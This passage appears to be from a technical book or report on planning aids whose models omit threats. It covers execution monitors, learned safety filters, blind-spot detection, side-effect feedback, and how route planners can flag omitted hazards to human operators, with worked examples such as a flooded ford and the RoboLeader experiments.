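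The table shows the expected results for 1,000 stretches of road, 20 of them soft, if the errors follow a normal distribution. The driver loses 5 minutes checking the ground after each false alarm, and loses 200 minutes for each missed soft stretch.

| Shortfall that triggers an alarm | False alarms | Soft stretches missed | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km/h | 155 | 1.3 | 1,045 |
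| 3 km/h | 65 | 3.2 | 962 |
| 4 km/h | 22 | 6.2 | 1,346 |
| 5 km/h | 6 | 10 | 2,030 |
| 6 km/h | 1.3 | 13.8 | 2,772 |

The 3 km/h threshold is the cheapest of these, although about four in five of its alarms are false. A driver who kept finding firm ground might well stop getting out to check, which would invalidate the calculation.

Waiting for a second reading helps. The program in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) starts to revise its model only after repeated failures, such as the same rule making a wrong prediction twice in a row. If the truck takes two readings on each stretch, with independent errors, and the monitor raises an alarm only when both exceed 2 km/h, there are 25 false alarms and 2.6 misses, and the total time lost is 640 minutes. But the truck has to drive further onto the soft ground to take the second reading, which may be acceptable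 in mud but not at the edge of a missing bridge.

A designer can calculate the false-alarm rate from ordinary driving alone. Calculating the miss rate also requires the 5 km/h figure, which depends on knowing what soft ground does to a truck. No such figure exists for a threat that nobody has studied, so a monitor can have a guaranteed false-alarm rate but an unknown miss rate.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) offers a false-alarm guarantee of this kind. Its method leaves the world model unchanged and estimates what change in the effects of the machine's actions would explain the observations. The choice of possible explanations matters because a truck monitor that could explain a loss of speed only by a weak engine would call for more power, which might dig the wheels in deeper.

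### Threats that give no warning

Some threats cause no mismatch between predicted and observed effects, so the monitor cannot detect them. When the printer robot delivers a hot part, its model predicts that the worker will end up with the part, and the worker does. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, even though the part burns the worker's hand. A temperature sensor alone would not help, because a program also has to compare the reading with a safe limit.

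Other threats produce no detectable difference until it is too late to respond. A monitor of the car's speed and tilt would have found nothing unusual on the road to the collapsed bridge in Hickory until the car began to fall. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and firm braking, so a warning has to come at least that far ahead. A forward-facing sensor might provide one if the software is designed to brake for a missing road surface.

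Checking predictions before acting on them can give an earlier warning. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trains a second network on the same data as the world model. This network reconstructs each scene that the world model predicts, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unlike anything in the training data. The planner can take this into account while choosing a plan. The method significantly improved the results of DINO-WM, an existing world model. However, it works only if the threat changes the predicted scene; for example, a hot part may look the same as a cold one.

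### Side effects and how people can report them

Saisubramanian and colleagues call harm like the worker's burn a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect of a machine's actions that its model leaves out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines side effects more broadly, as any change in the real world, harmful or harmless, that a plan causes and the goal did not prescribe.

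Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties. The table applies these properties to the hot part and to the truck on soft ground.

| Property | Range | Hot part | Soft ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Serious | Usually mild |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Not | Reversible with a tow |
| Avoidability | Whether some plan completes the task without it | Avoidable with coolant | Avoidable by another road |
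| Frequency | Common or rare | Common | Rare |
| Predictability | Happens every time or only sometimes | Every time, if the part is fresh | Sometimes |
| Observability | Whether the machine can observe it | Unobserved | Observed as lost speed |
| Effect on the task | Prevents completion or not | Does not | May do |

Soft ground interferes with the truck's task, so an execution monitor has a good chance of detecting it, but somebody has to report the burn because it changes nothing that the robot measures.

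Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, compare several ways of doing so. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model leaves out the fact that the box dirties rugs. A person can give feedback in three practical ways:

- **Approval.** The robot presents actions chosen at random, and the person approves or rejects each one.
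- **Correction.** The person watches the robot work, stops it when it chooses an unacceptable action and specifies a better one.
- **Demonstration.** The person performs the whole task. The program assumes that wherever the robot would have acted differently, its own action causes a side effect.

A program learns from this feedback to predict the penalty for situations that nobody has commented on. The planner then handles two objectives in strict order. It finds the lowest possible cost for the main task, and then solves

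minimise the side-effect penalty, subject to cost ≤ lowest cost + slack

The slack is the largest loss on the main task that the user will accept. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the program plans once as usual and once with every harmful action forbidden, then calculates how much worse the second plan does on the main task. In the ford example, this is the 15 minutes that route C adds. With any less slack, the planner would still recommend route B, however many drivers had reported the flood.

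The researchers tested this on simulated box-pushing and driving tasks on 15-by-15 grids. The slack needed to avoid side effects was typically within 15% of the task's cost. Corrections required the fewest examples. Strict approval, which rejects every action with a side effect, greatly reduced the penalty after 500 queries. More demonstrations did not always help, because they contained too few examples of harmful actions. The tests used up to 7,000 queries, far more than most people would answer.

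The robot learned less well when the researchers removed the type of floor from its data. It then received a penalty for the same push on some occasions but not on others, and nothing in the data distinguished them. Feedback can supply a missing penalty, but the program needs a feature in its data to associate with the penalty.

The slack method puts the main task first, so it is unsuitable for preventing serious injuries. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict it to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. If the slack is too small to avoid all the harm, the planner's solution still causes the rest. That may be reasonable for a dirty rug, but preventing injuries requires a hard constraint.

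If rugs cover the whole floor, no plan avoids the damage. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that the person change the surroundings, for instance by removing a rug, and let the robot plan again. Their program chooses the change that most reduces the penalty after subtracting the cost of the change. A barrier at the Hickory bridge would have been such a change.

### Finding an agent's blind spots

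Feedback can also train a program to identify situations in which its own decisions are unreliable. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers agents that learn in a simulator and then work in the real world. A driving agent whose simulator contained no ambulances will keep driving when one approaches, because its software represents the road the same way with or without an ambulance.

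A blind spot is a situation, as the agent represents it, that matches at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable. One rejected action therefore proves a blind spot, but no number of approved actions can rule one out, since a bad case may not have come up yet. Demonstrations are weaker evidence than corrections, because an agent can act differently from an expert without being wrong.

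Their program first estimates how reliable the labels are and combines them. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabelled situations, giving extra weight to the rare examples of blind spots. When the classifier predicts one, the agent asks for help. Retraining the agent would not solve the problem, because it cannot tell apart two situations that require different actions.

In one experiment, the agent flew a bird between pipes in a video game. Flying high was dangerous near copper pipes and safe near steel ones, but the agent had no information about the pipes' material. The table shows the agent's average score when the helper objected only to serious mistakes.

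| How the agent decided when to ask | Score | Steps at which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.7 | 100% |
| Learned from corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −186.5 | 23% |
| Never asked | −316.2 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections, the agent asked at only one step in seven and made up 58% of the difference in score between never asking and always asking. That is a useful gain, but it still scored far below an agent that always asked.

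The agent did worse with the reviewed demonstrations than with no help. The expert flew low from the start. In the review, the helper correctly accepted the agent's slightly different opening moves, so the agent did not ask for help there. It then flew high, into a region that no demonstration had covered. Records of careful drivers could mislead a route planner in the same way, because careful drivers rarely get close enough to a hazard to show where it begins.

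A second game, about catching fruit, gave similar results. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of blind spots it finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and has a maximum of 1. When the helper objected only to serious mistakes, the classifier scored 0.52 on situations without labels if it was trained on corrections, and 0.15 and 0.27 if it was trained on the two kinds of demonstration. Labels on randomly chosen situations gave higher scores, 0.70 and 0.83, but people can't easily give feedback on random moments from a task.

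The helper in both games was a program that had already learned the true task. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the helper is always right. In its driving simulation, the agent had trained without ambulances and the simulated human had trained without trucks. The method trained a blind-spot classifier for each and gave control to whichever had the lower predicted risk. This did almost as well as the best possible way of sharing control, and much better than either driving alone.

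The program also had to ignore irrelevant differences, such as trees that were green in the agent's simulator and red in the other settings. When the researchers let the program use every feature, it associated red trees with blind spots and always gave the human control. To prevent this, the full method keeps only features that help predict what the human does, so it keeps ambulances and drops the colour of trees.

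Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that their method does not handle joint blind spots, where both the agent and the human would go wrong. The Hickory bridge at night was such a case for the map and the driver. The method also needs an available feature that correlates with the danger. If the agent's sensors provide a signal for only 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over control for those, but not for the rest.

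### Monitors that can override the planner

Some designs add a monitor that can reject the planner's action and substitute a safer one without waiting for a person. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking in Tempe was one, but Uber disabled it during self-driving. Such a monitor has a big advantage over a language model that reviews a plan in advance, because it can respond to what happens after the plan begins.

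*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a learned safety filter. At each step, the filter receives the current observation and the action that the robot's task program proposes. It estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking that action. If not, a backup program chooses the action instead. The filter works with any task program and can cover failures that are difficult to describe by hand.

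A filter learns from futures that a world model generates, so the world model's errors carry over to the filter. In one example from the paper, the robot approaches a failure in an unfamiliar scene, but the world model predicts images that show it suddenly somewhere safe, so a filter that relies on this prediction approves the action.

A monitor catches fewer of a planner's omissions when their models share gaps. Suppose the planner's model leaves out 10% of threats and the monitor's leaves out 20%. If the omissions are unrelated, only 2% of threats are missing from both. Now suppose both models use the same map, and threats missing from that map account for 8 percentage points of each figure. Both then miss that 8%, plus about 0.3% through unrelated omissions. The share missed by both is about four times as large, even though each model still leaves out the same percentage of threats as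 before.

The same thing can happen inside a neural network. A world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and a filter that receives only this list cannot use anything the compression discarded. If a dry ford and a flooded ford produce the same list, the filter must either approve both or reject both.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs. In the first, the filter uses the list from a finished world model. In the second, the world model also learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and shares its list with the filter. In the third, the filter has a separate network trained only on the safety labels. Safe and unsafe states overlapped the least in the third design, and the robot refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

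This is good evidence for keeping the monitor's data separate from the planner's. But the separate network learned what counted as unsafe from labels that people had written. If those people had never considered floods, or had only photographs of dry fords, the filter would have the same gap as the planner. An independent monitor needs different sensors or different knowledge, and ideally designers who did not write the planner's list of hazards.

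Filters can also become more cautious when their predictions start to fail. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the predicted state with the one inferred from the latest observation. It uses recent errors to set a range of plausible states, then judges an action by the worst state in that range. Growing errors on a slippery road would widen the range and make the filter reject riskier actions. However, every prediction might be accurate on the approach to a missing bridge, so the range would stay narrow.

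### Unfamiliar scenes and real hazards

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. This protects against dangers that nobody has labelled, but it also rejects unfamiliar states that are harmless. It leaves familiar dangers, such as a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove, to other checks.

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, might distinguish hazards from merely unusual features because they have learned about many dangers from their training data. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) tests several of them with separate questions about hazards and unusual features. Many earlier tests only required models to judge whether a scene was safe, so a model that labeled every strange scene unsafe could do well if the dangerous examples also happened to be strange. The separate questions expose this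 failure.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a test of a detector on images from a boat. The detector compares each camera frame with earlier experience and flags the frame if the best match has a similarity below 0.7625. It flagged all the hazards and about 4% of the ordinary frames. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test was small and the researchers created the hazards by editing ordinary images. A monitor that finds all 20 hazards in a test, for example, could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

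The 4% false-alarm rate matters more in daily use. The system processes a frame every one to two seconds, so it would wrongly flag 72 to 144 ordinary frames an hour. Consecutive frames look alike, so these would probably cluster into fewer, longer alarms. If one frame in a thousand contained a hazard, about 2.4% of flagged frames would contain one. The processing rate may be adequate for a slow boat, but a car at 40 mph travels 18 to 36 metres between checks.

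In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025) report 91.2% accuracy in user studies with 30 people for a system that lets a mobile robot identify and report hazards. Accuracy combines false alarms and misses in one figure, but a buyer needs to know the rate of each. If hazards appeared in 8.8% of scenes, a monitor that never raised an alarm would also be 91.2% accurate.

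When the boat's detector raises an alarm, the boat performs a fallback manoeuvre to stay safe until a person takes control. The person may have only seconds to decide what to do, and a low similarity score does not show what is dangerous about the scene.

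## Telling the operator what the plan leaves out

The boat's detector can only warn that a scene looks unfamiliar. An aid can give a much more useful warning about a known threat, because somebody can already name it and usually knows where it is. Suppose the county road office knows that the ford on route B floods after heavy rain, but the planner's model has no entry for water. The aid can still display the road office's note beside the route before the driver sets off.

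A notice like this does not change the model. It relies on the operator, who may know whether the omission matters today. It therefore works only if the operator sees it in time, understands it and has a better option than driving on.

### Four forms of notice

| Notice | Data it needs | When it appears | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of exclusions in a manual | The designer's knowledge of what the model omits | Before use, if the operator reads it | Avoid some uses of the aid, or plan separate checks |
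| Statement attached to each plan | The same list, or a record of what the request left out | With every plan | Check the named threats, or supply the missing details |
| Flag | The threat's location and the planned route | Only when the route passes near the threat | Reroute, accept the risk or ask for an alternative |
| Mark on the map | The threat's location | Whenever that part of the map is on screen | Notice it and compare it with the route |

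HERE warns in its manual that a routing request without the truck's details can't avoid many restrictions. The warning is easy to write, and it reaches the developer who builds the request. The driver on the weak road probably never sees it, and even a driver who read it wouldn't learn which restrictions are on that day's route.

A list of exclusions can also mislead. If a manual says that the planner ignores floods, fallen trees and livestock, a driver may reasonably conclude that it does consider weak bridges. A longer list would not solve this, because McCarthy's listener can always name another hazard. Listing what the planner does check is safer. The designer can copy that list from the model, which is finite, and add that the planner checks nothing else.

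A statement attached to every plan at least reaches the operator, but people will soon stop reading it if the wording never changes. "Forecasts may be wrong" would have taught the airline pilots nothing, since they already knew that summer storms are changeable and still didn't apply this to the eastern route.

A statement of what the plan leaves out is more useful if it is specific to the request. For example, the planner can display "No truck weight entered, so axle limits not checked" using only the data in the request, and the driver can fix the problem by entering a weight.

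The Moon-walk experiment partly tests the effect of a general warning about an aid's limits. All its participants knew that the program's costs were wrong, yet some still made their paths worse. This suggests that people need to know where a model is wrong, not only that it is wrong. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment cannot show how much the warning helped.

A mark on the map shows where the threat is, but the operator has to notice it. Most of the pilots who could get a route from the program viewed it only on the national map, where a small mark beside one leg would be easy to miss. Some pilots also planned the start of a flight using the forecast weather instead of the current weather they needed, apparently unaware of which was on screen. Smith and colleagues concluded that a label is not enough in such cases and the display must make its state very obvious.

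Adding more marks can make each one harder to find. In an experiment by Westerbeek and Maes with maps of New York, people using cluttered maps more often missed essential information and relied on unimportant details. *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) cites that result and reports a similar difficulty. Participants chose routes for a team of soldiers with limited energy. When the screen showed the most information, participants did not agree on which source they preferred, and many preferred sources unsuitable for the mission.

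### A flag for a flooded ford

A flag appears only when a recorded threat lies on or near the planned route. The planner does not need to understand the threat, because a separate program can compare the finished route with a database of hazards. For route B, this could work as follows:

1. The planner returns route B as a list of road sections, with a total time of 110 minutes.
2. The flagging program finds every hazard record within, say, 50 metres of those sections.
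3. It drops records that have expired and lists the rest in the order in which the driver will reach them.
4. For each record, it blocks the affected road section and runs the planner again to find the extra time needed to avoid the threat.
5. The driver responds to each flag before the aid starts giving directions.

The driver might see this list:

| Not considered in this route | Latest report | Extra time to avoid it |
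|---|---|---|
| Leaning tree, 12 km | A driver, four months ago | 9 minutes |
| Ford that floods after heavy rain, 38 km | Road office, yesterday | 15 minutes |

The driver passed the spot last week and saw that the tree was gone, so she accepts that flag and gives this as her reason. It rained all night, so she asks the aid to avoid the ford. The planner returns route C, which takes 125 minutes, and the program checks that route too, since it may cross other hazards.

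She could instead have asked for a different type of route, such as one that crosses the river by a bridge. This is the better choice if the river has several fords, because if she blocks only the recorded ford, the planner may route her to another one a mile downstream.

The program calculated the extra 15 minutes by an ordinary search, and the driver only had to decide whether avoiding the risk was worth that much time. Nobody had to estimate the probability of a flood or how bad it would be to drive into one. By the earlier calculation, route C is better if the probability of a flood is above 1.5%, and after a night of rain she can be fairly sure that it is.

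The method needs a record of the threat. If the road office has never entered the ford in the database, route B appears without a flag. The record must also include something the program can match to the plan. For the ford that is a location, and for the printer robot it could be a type of object, such as a freshly printed part.

Records can include information that nobody has confirmed yet. According to the lawsuit over the Hickory bridge, Google had a user's report of the collapse under review. A flag could have shown drivers that report in the meantime. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, but a flag doesn't close the road, so a false report would take a little of each driver's attention and perhaps cause a detour.

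Some known threats should go into the planner instead of being flagged to the operator. If the map company has a weight limit on file and the haulier has entered the truck's weight, the planner can compare the two and rule out the road. A flag would make a person do this comparison on every trip, and eventually someone would get it wrong. Flags are better for hazards like the ford, where the danger depends on conditions that only a person can judge.

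Flags can also push routes towards unrecorded threats. Suppose the three fastest routes each cross a different ford, and only two of the fords are in the database. A driver who avoids every flag will end up on the third route, which has no flag but may be just as dangerous. The same thing happened when the planner switched from the doubtful bridge to the unmarked ford.

### Too many flags

People who receive many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss them unread, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Adding more warnings can therefore reduce the number of threats that operators deal with, even if some of the added warnings are about real threats.

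Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 trips would meet a real hazard. A narrow rule that uses only recent reports raises 60 flags and covers 14 of the 20. A broad rule that uses every report on file raises 600 flags and covers 19.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 trips | 60 | 600 |
| Real hazards flagged | 14 | 19 |
| Flags that are irrelevant | 77% | 97% |
| Share of flags that drivers read (assumed) | 80% | 30% |
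| Real hazards that drivers read about | 11.2 | 5.7 |

The broad rule is better only if drivers read at least 59% of its flags (11.2 / 19). The reading rates are invented, so a haulier would need to measure them. A simple way is to add a few flags for hazards it has already checked and count how many drivers respond sensibly.

Asking for a reason is partly meant to slow the driver down, but a driver who has to give ten reasons before leaving the depot will type "ok" in each box. A designer could ask for reasons only when the possible harm is severe. The reasons can also be used to correct the records. If five drivers report that the tree has gone, the road office can delete the record, and nobody has to dismiss that flag again.

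### Who carries the risk after a flag

A flag also creates a record that the driver knew about the threat. If she accepts the ford and the river sweeps the truck away, the haulier can cite the reason she typed for accepting it. The flag may therefore protect the haulier from a lawsuit without making the driver any safer.

This is a serious objection when the driver has no real choice. A haulier that penalises late deliveries and allows no time for a 15-minute detour has in effect chosen route B, whatever the driver clicks. The flag should then go to whoever sets the schedule. Uber's arrangement in Tempe had the same weakness, because the company left emergency braking to an operator and rarely checked whether she was watching the road.

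A haulier can check whether its flags reduce risk or only shift blame by counting how many flagged fords drivers cross in wet weather, which should be fewer than before if the flags reduce risk. If the number hasn't changed and the haulier just has more acknowledgements on file, the flags have shifted the blame without reducing the risk.

### RoboLeader and the value of a reason

A flag has to contain enough for the operator to judge it, but extra detail can do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested how much explanation people need when a planning aid is sometimes wrong. In each of two experiments, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles and accepted or rejected each route change that a program called RoboLeader recommended.

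Each participant completed three scenarios of about half an hour each. In each scenario, RoboLeader made six recommendations, of which four were right and two were wrong. Participants also received messages from a commander, which sometimes reported that a hazard on the current route had cleared. The convoy should then have stayed on its route, but RoboLeader did not use these reports and recommended leaving it anyway, just as the planner in the truck example did not use the axle weight.

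Participants were busy watching camera images for armed people and answering the commander's questions. But the simulation paused while they decided about a route, so they were not rushed in that decision.

The researchers randomly assigned 20 participants in each experiment to each level of explanation:

- **Recommendation only.** RoboLeader recommended a change of route and gave no reason.
- **With a reason.** The message also named the cause, such as dense fog.
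- **With a reason and its age.** The message also gave the time since RoboLeader had received the information, such as one, four or six hours.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route, and the researchers told participants that the alternative was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both.

A wrong acceptance means following one of the six bad recommendations, and a wrong rejection means refusing one of the twelve good ones. The table shows the average rate of each.

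| | Recommendation only | With a reason | With a reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on current route only** | | | |
| Wrong acceptances | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Wrong rejections | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| Wrong acceptances | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Wrong rejections | 31% | 32% | 26% |

With limited information about the routes, giving a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds. Adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Both differences were statistically significant. Wrong rejections hardly changed, so the participants who received a reason had not simply become more suspicious of everything. (A later table by Wright and colleagues has slightly lower counts of wrong rejections for this experiment, but the pattern is similar.)

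Perhaps the reason gave participants something to check. A person who reads "dense fog" can look for a message from the commander about fog, but someone given only a recommendation doesn't know what to look for. Six of the eight people who accepted all six bad recommendations had received no reasons.

Wright and colleagues attribute the reversal to ambiguity. A four-hour-old report might be out of date or still accurate, and the participants had no rule for deciding which. If they are right, a flag about the ford that says "reported 14 hours ago" should also explain what that age implies, for instance that the river usually stays high for a day after heavy rain. Nobody tested that remedy in these experiments.

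The group that received only a reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but it rated RoboLeader significantly less usable than the other two groups did and trusted it significantly less than the group that was also given the age. A company that chose between these displays by user preference could easily discard the most effective one.

### More information and more rejections

When the map showed hazards on both routes, the level of explanation made no significant difference to either kind of error. The larger change was between the two experiments, where wrong acceptances by operators who received no reasons fell from 54% to 17%, but their wrong rejections rose from 7% to 31%. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, also reports that the extra information led to more rejections at every level of explanation.

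Whether that is an improvement depends on what each error costs. Without reasons, participants in the second experiment made 2.25 fewer wrong acceptances on average and 2.90 more wrong rejections. The extra information was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance cost at least 1.3 times as much as a wrong rejection:

2.90 / 2.25 ≈ 1.3

Wrong acceptances were already rare among participants who received a reason. For them, the extra information prevented only 0.24 wrong acceptances per person and added 2.70 wrong rejections, so it would help overall only if a wrong acceptance did more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

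For a convoy, a wrong rejection may well be worse than a wrong acceptance. A wrong rejection kept the vehicles on a route with a real hazard. In the first experiment, a wrong acceptance meant leaving a safe route for another that was at least as safe. A designer who measured complacency by counting only wrong acceptances would have missed the more dangerous error.

These comparisons between the experiments are rough, because different people took part and the reasons were longer in the second one. Nearly all the participants were young, with an average age of 21, and RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. People who use a planner that is wrong once in a thousand trips may give its reasons much less attention.

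RoboLeader's messages also explained why it recommended a route, while a flag describes something the planner ignored. The results support naming a specific hazard that the operator can check, but they don't show how operators respond when the planner left a hazard out of its calculation.

### Showing the routes that the planner did not choose

An operator who rejects a flagged route needs an alternative. After watching pilots accept the eastern route between two storms, Smith and colleagues recommended that the program find the best route of each distinct type, such as one on each side of a storm, and leave the choice to the pilot. They speculated that having to choose would make pilots look at the weather and consider which route would be better if the forecast was wrong.

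The number of types may be small enough for this to be practical. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which people and planning programs worked on the same route problems. Their solutions generally fell into two to six types.

Smith and colleagues also proposed an alert for routes that pass "too close" to a developing problem. Such an alert requires an estimate of the forecast's error, but the program does not have to assign a penalty to flying into a storm. Suppose the predicted position of a storm can be off by up to 15 miles for each hour of the forecast. The program would warn the pilot about a route that passes 40 miles from the predicted position in three hours, because the error could be as large as 45 miles by then. It would not warn the pilot if the route passed at that distance in one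 hour, when the error could be at most 15 miles.

Their other option was to have the program withhold such routes. This would have protected the pilots in Case 3 from the eastern suggestion, but it takes a judgement away from the pilot. In Case 4, a strict rule might also have hidden the northern route, which 17 of the 30 pilots preferred. Withholding makes most sense when the possible harm is severe and the operator has no information that could change the decision. A warning is better when the operator may know more than the program.

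In making these proposals, Smith and colleagues cautioned that pilots may fixate on the routes the program displays and overlook a better one it missed, or fail to notice that a displayed route is poor. The same could happen with flags, if a driver deals with both items on the list and then stops thinking about the road. Smith and colleagues also wanted pilots to keep the tools for drawing their own routes, even when the program offered suggestions, because pilots differ in their preferences and in how they understand a situation. They did not test any of these changes in the experiment.

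### Routes scored on criteria the planner ignored

Perelman and colleagues built and tested two displays for soldiers who direct unmanned combat vehicles. The existing display connected the vehicle's position to its destination with a line that did not follow the actual path. The new Transparent Route Planner showed the full path across the terrain.

To test it, the researchers asked participants to draw the route they expected the vehicle to take, and measured the error as the area between the drawing and the real route. The error was smaller with the new display in nearly all trials. This matters for omitted threats because people can use what they know about a place only if they can see that the route goes there. A driver who knows about the ford can't object to the route if the screen shows only a destination and an arrival time.

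The second display, the Comparator, plots up to three routes against several criteria. In one example, the planner searches for one route that saves fuel, another that keeps a good radio signal and a third that avoids possible roadside bombs. Each search uses a single criterion, but the display scores all three routes on every criterion. The routes use similar amounts of fuel, but the one that avoids bombs is much safer than the others, and its signal is about as good as that of the route planned for signal. A commander who had asked only for the lowest fuel use would see that the safer route uses little more.

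Like the flag for the ford, this shows a hazard beside the result even though the hazard played no part in the search. It needs more data, because the program must have a map of how dangerous each place is. But it can show that one route is slightly exposed to a threat and another badly exposed, whereas a simple flag shows only that both pass near it.

The Comparator also plots an overall score for each route. To calculate it, somebody has to decide how much a weaker signal matters compared with a bomb, which raises the weighting problem again. The score covers only the criteria on the display, so a route through a flooded ford may score best if flooding isn't one of them. A designer could omit the overall score and let the commander weigh the separate ones.

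In the test of the Comparator, all but one participant did better on multiple-choice questions about the vehicle's goals and reasoning with the new display than with the old one. This suggests that the new display helped people understand the vehicle, but the researchers did not measure whether people rejected more bad routes or fewer good ones. Both matter because more information can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, as it did for RoboLeader's users.

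### Commenting on the operator's own plan

An aid can also comment on a plan after the operator has made it, which researchers call critiquing. The flagging program for the ford could do this without any changes, because it can check a route a driver has drawn as easily as one from the planner.

Critiquing the operator's plan has an advantage over generating one when the model omits a threat. A planner that searches for the fastest route will tend to go through any omitted threat that takes time to avoid. A critic with the same omission can't warn the operator about the threat, but it doesn't steer them towards it, because it doesn't choose the route. The advantage shrinks if the operator also picks the fastest route.

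In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who drew their own routes noticed how close the storms were in Case 1, but some forgot about the wind in Case 2. A critic could have flagged the headwinds after the pilots drew their routes, which might have kept the benefit of drawing while correcting its main fault. None of the three versions of the program worked this way, so the experiment did not test the idea.

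Critiquing takes longer than accepting a suggestion, and an operator may take a lack of criticism as approval. A person with different information could catch some of what the program misses. Smith and colleagues suggested that flight crews and dispatchers review each other's proposed routes.

A program that critiques plans using an incomplete model can also lead people to reject a good plan. In Case 3, a program that treated the forecast as fact would have flagged turbulence on the sensible western route and no problems on the route between the storms. It would have led people to reject the safer route and accept the more dangerous one.

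The damage depends partly on how the operator uses the comment. One pilot in the automatic group gave up his western route because of forecast turbulence. A pilot in the request group found moderate turbulence on his western route, raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it, and eventually chose that route. A comment that gives the location and altitude of the turbulence, without an overall judgment of the route, makes that kind of adjustment easier.
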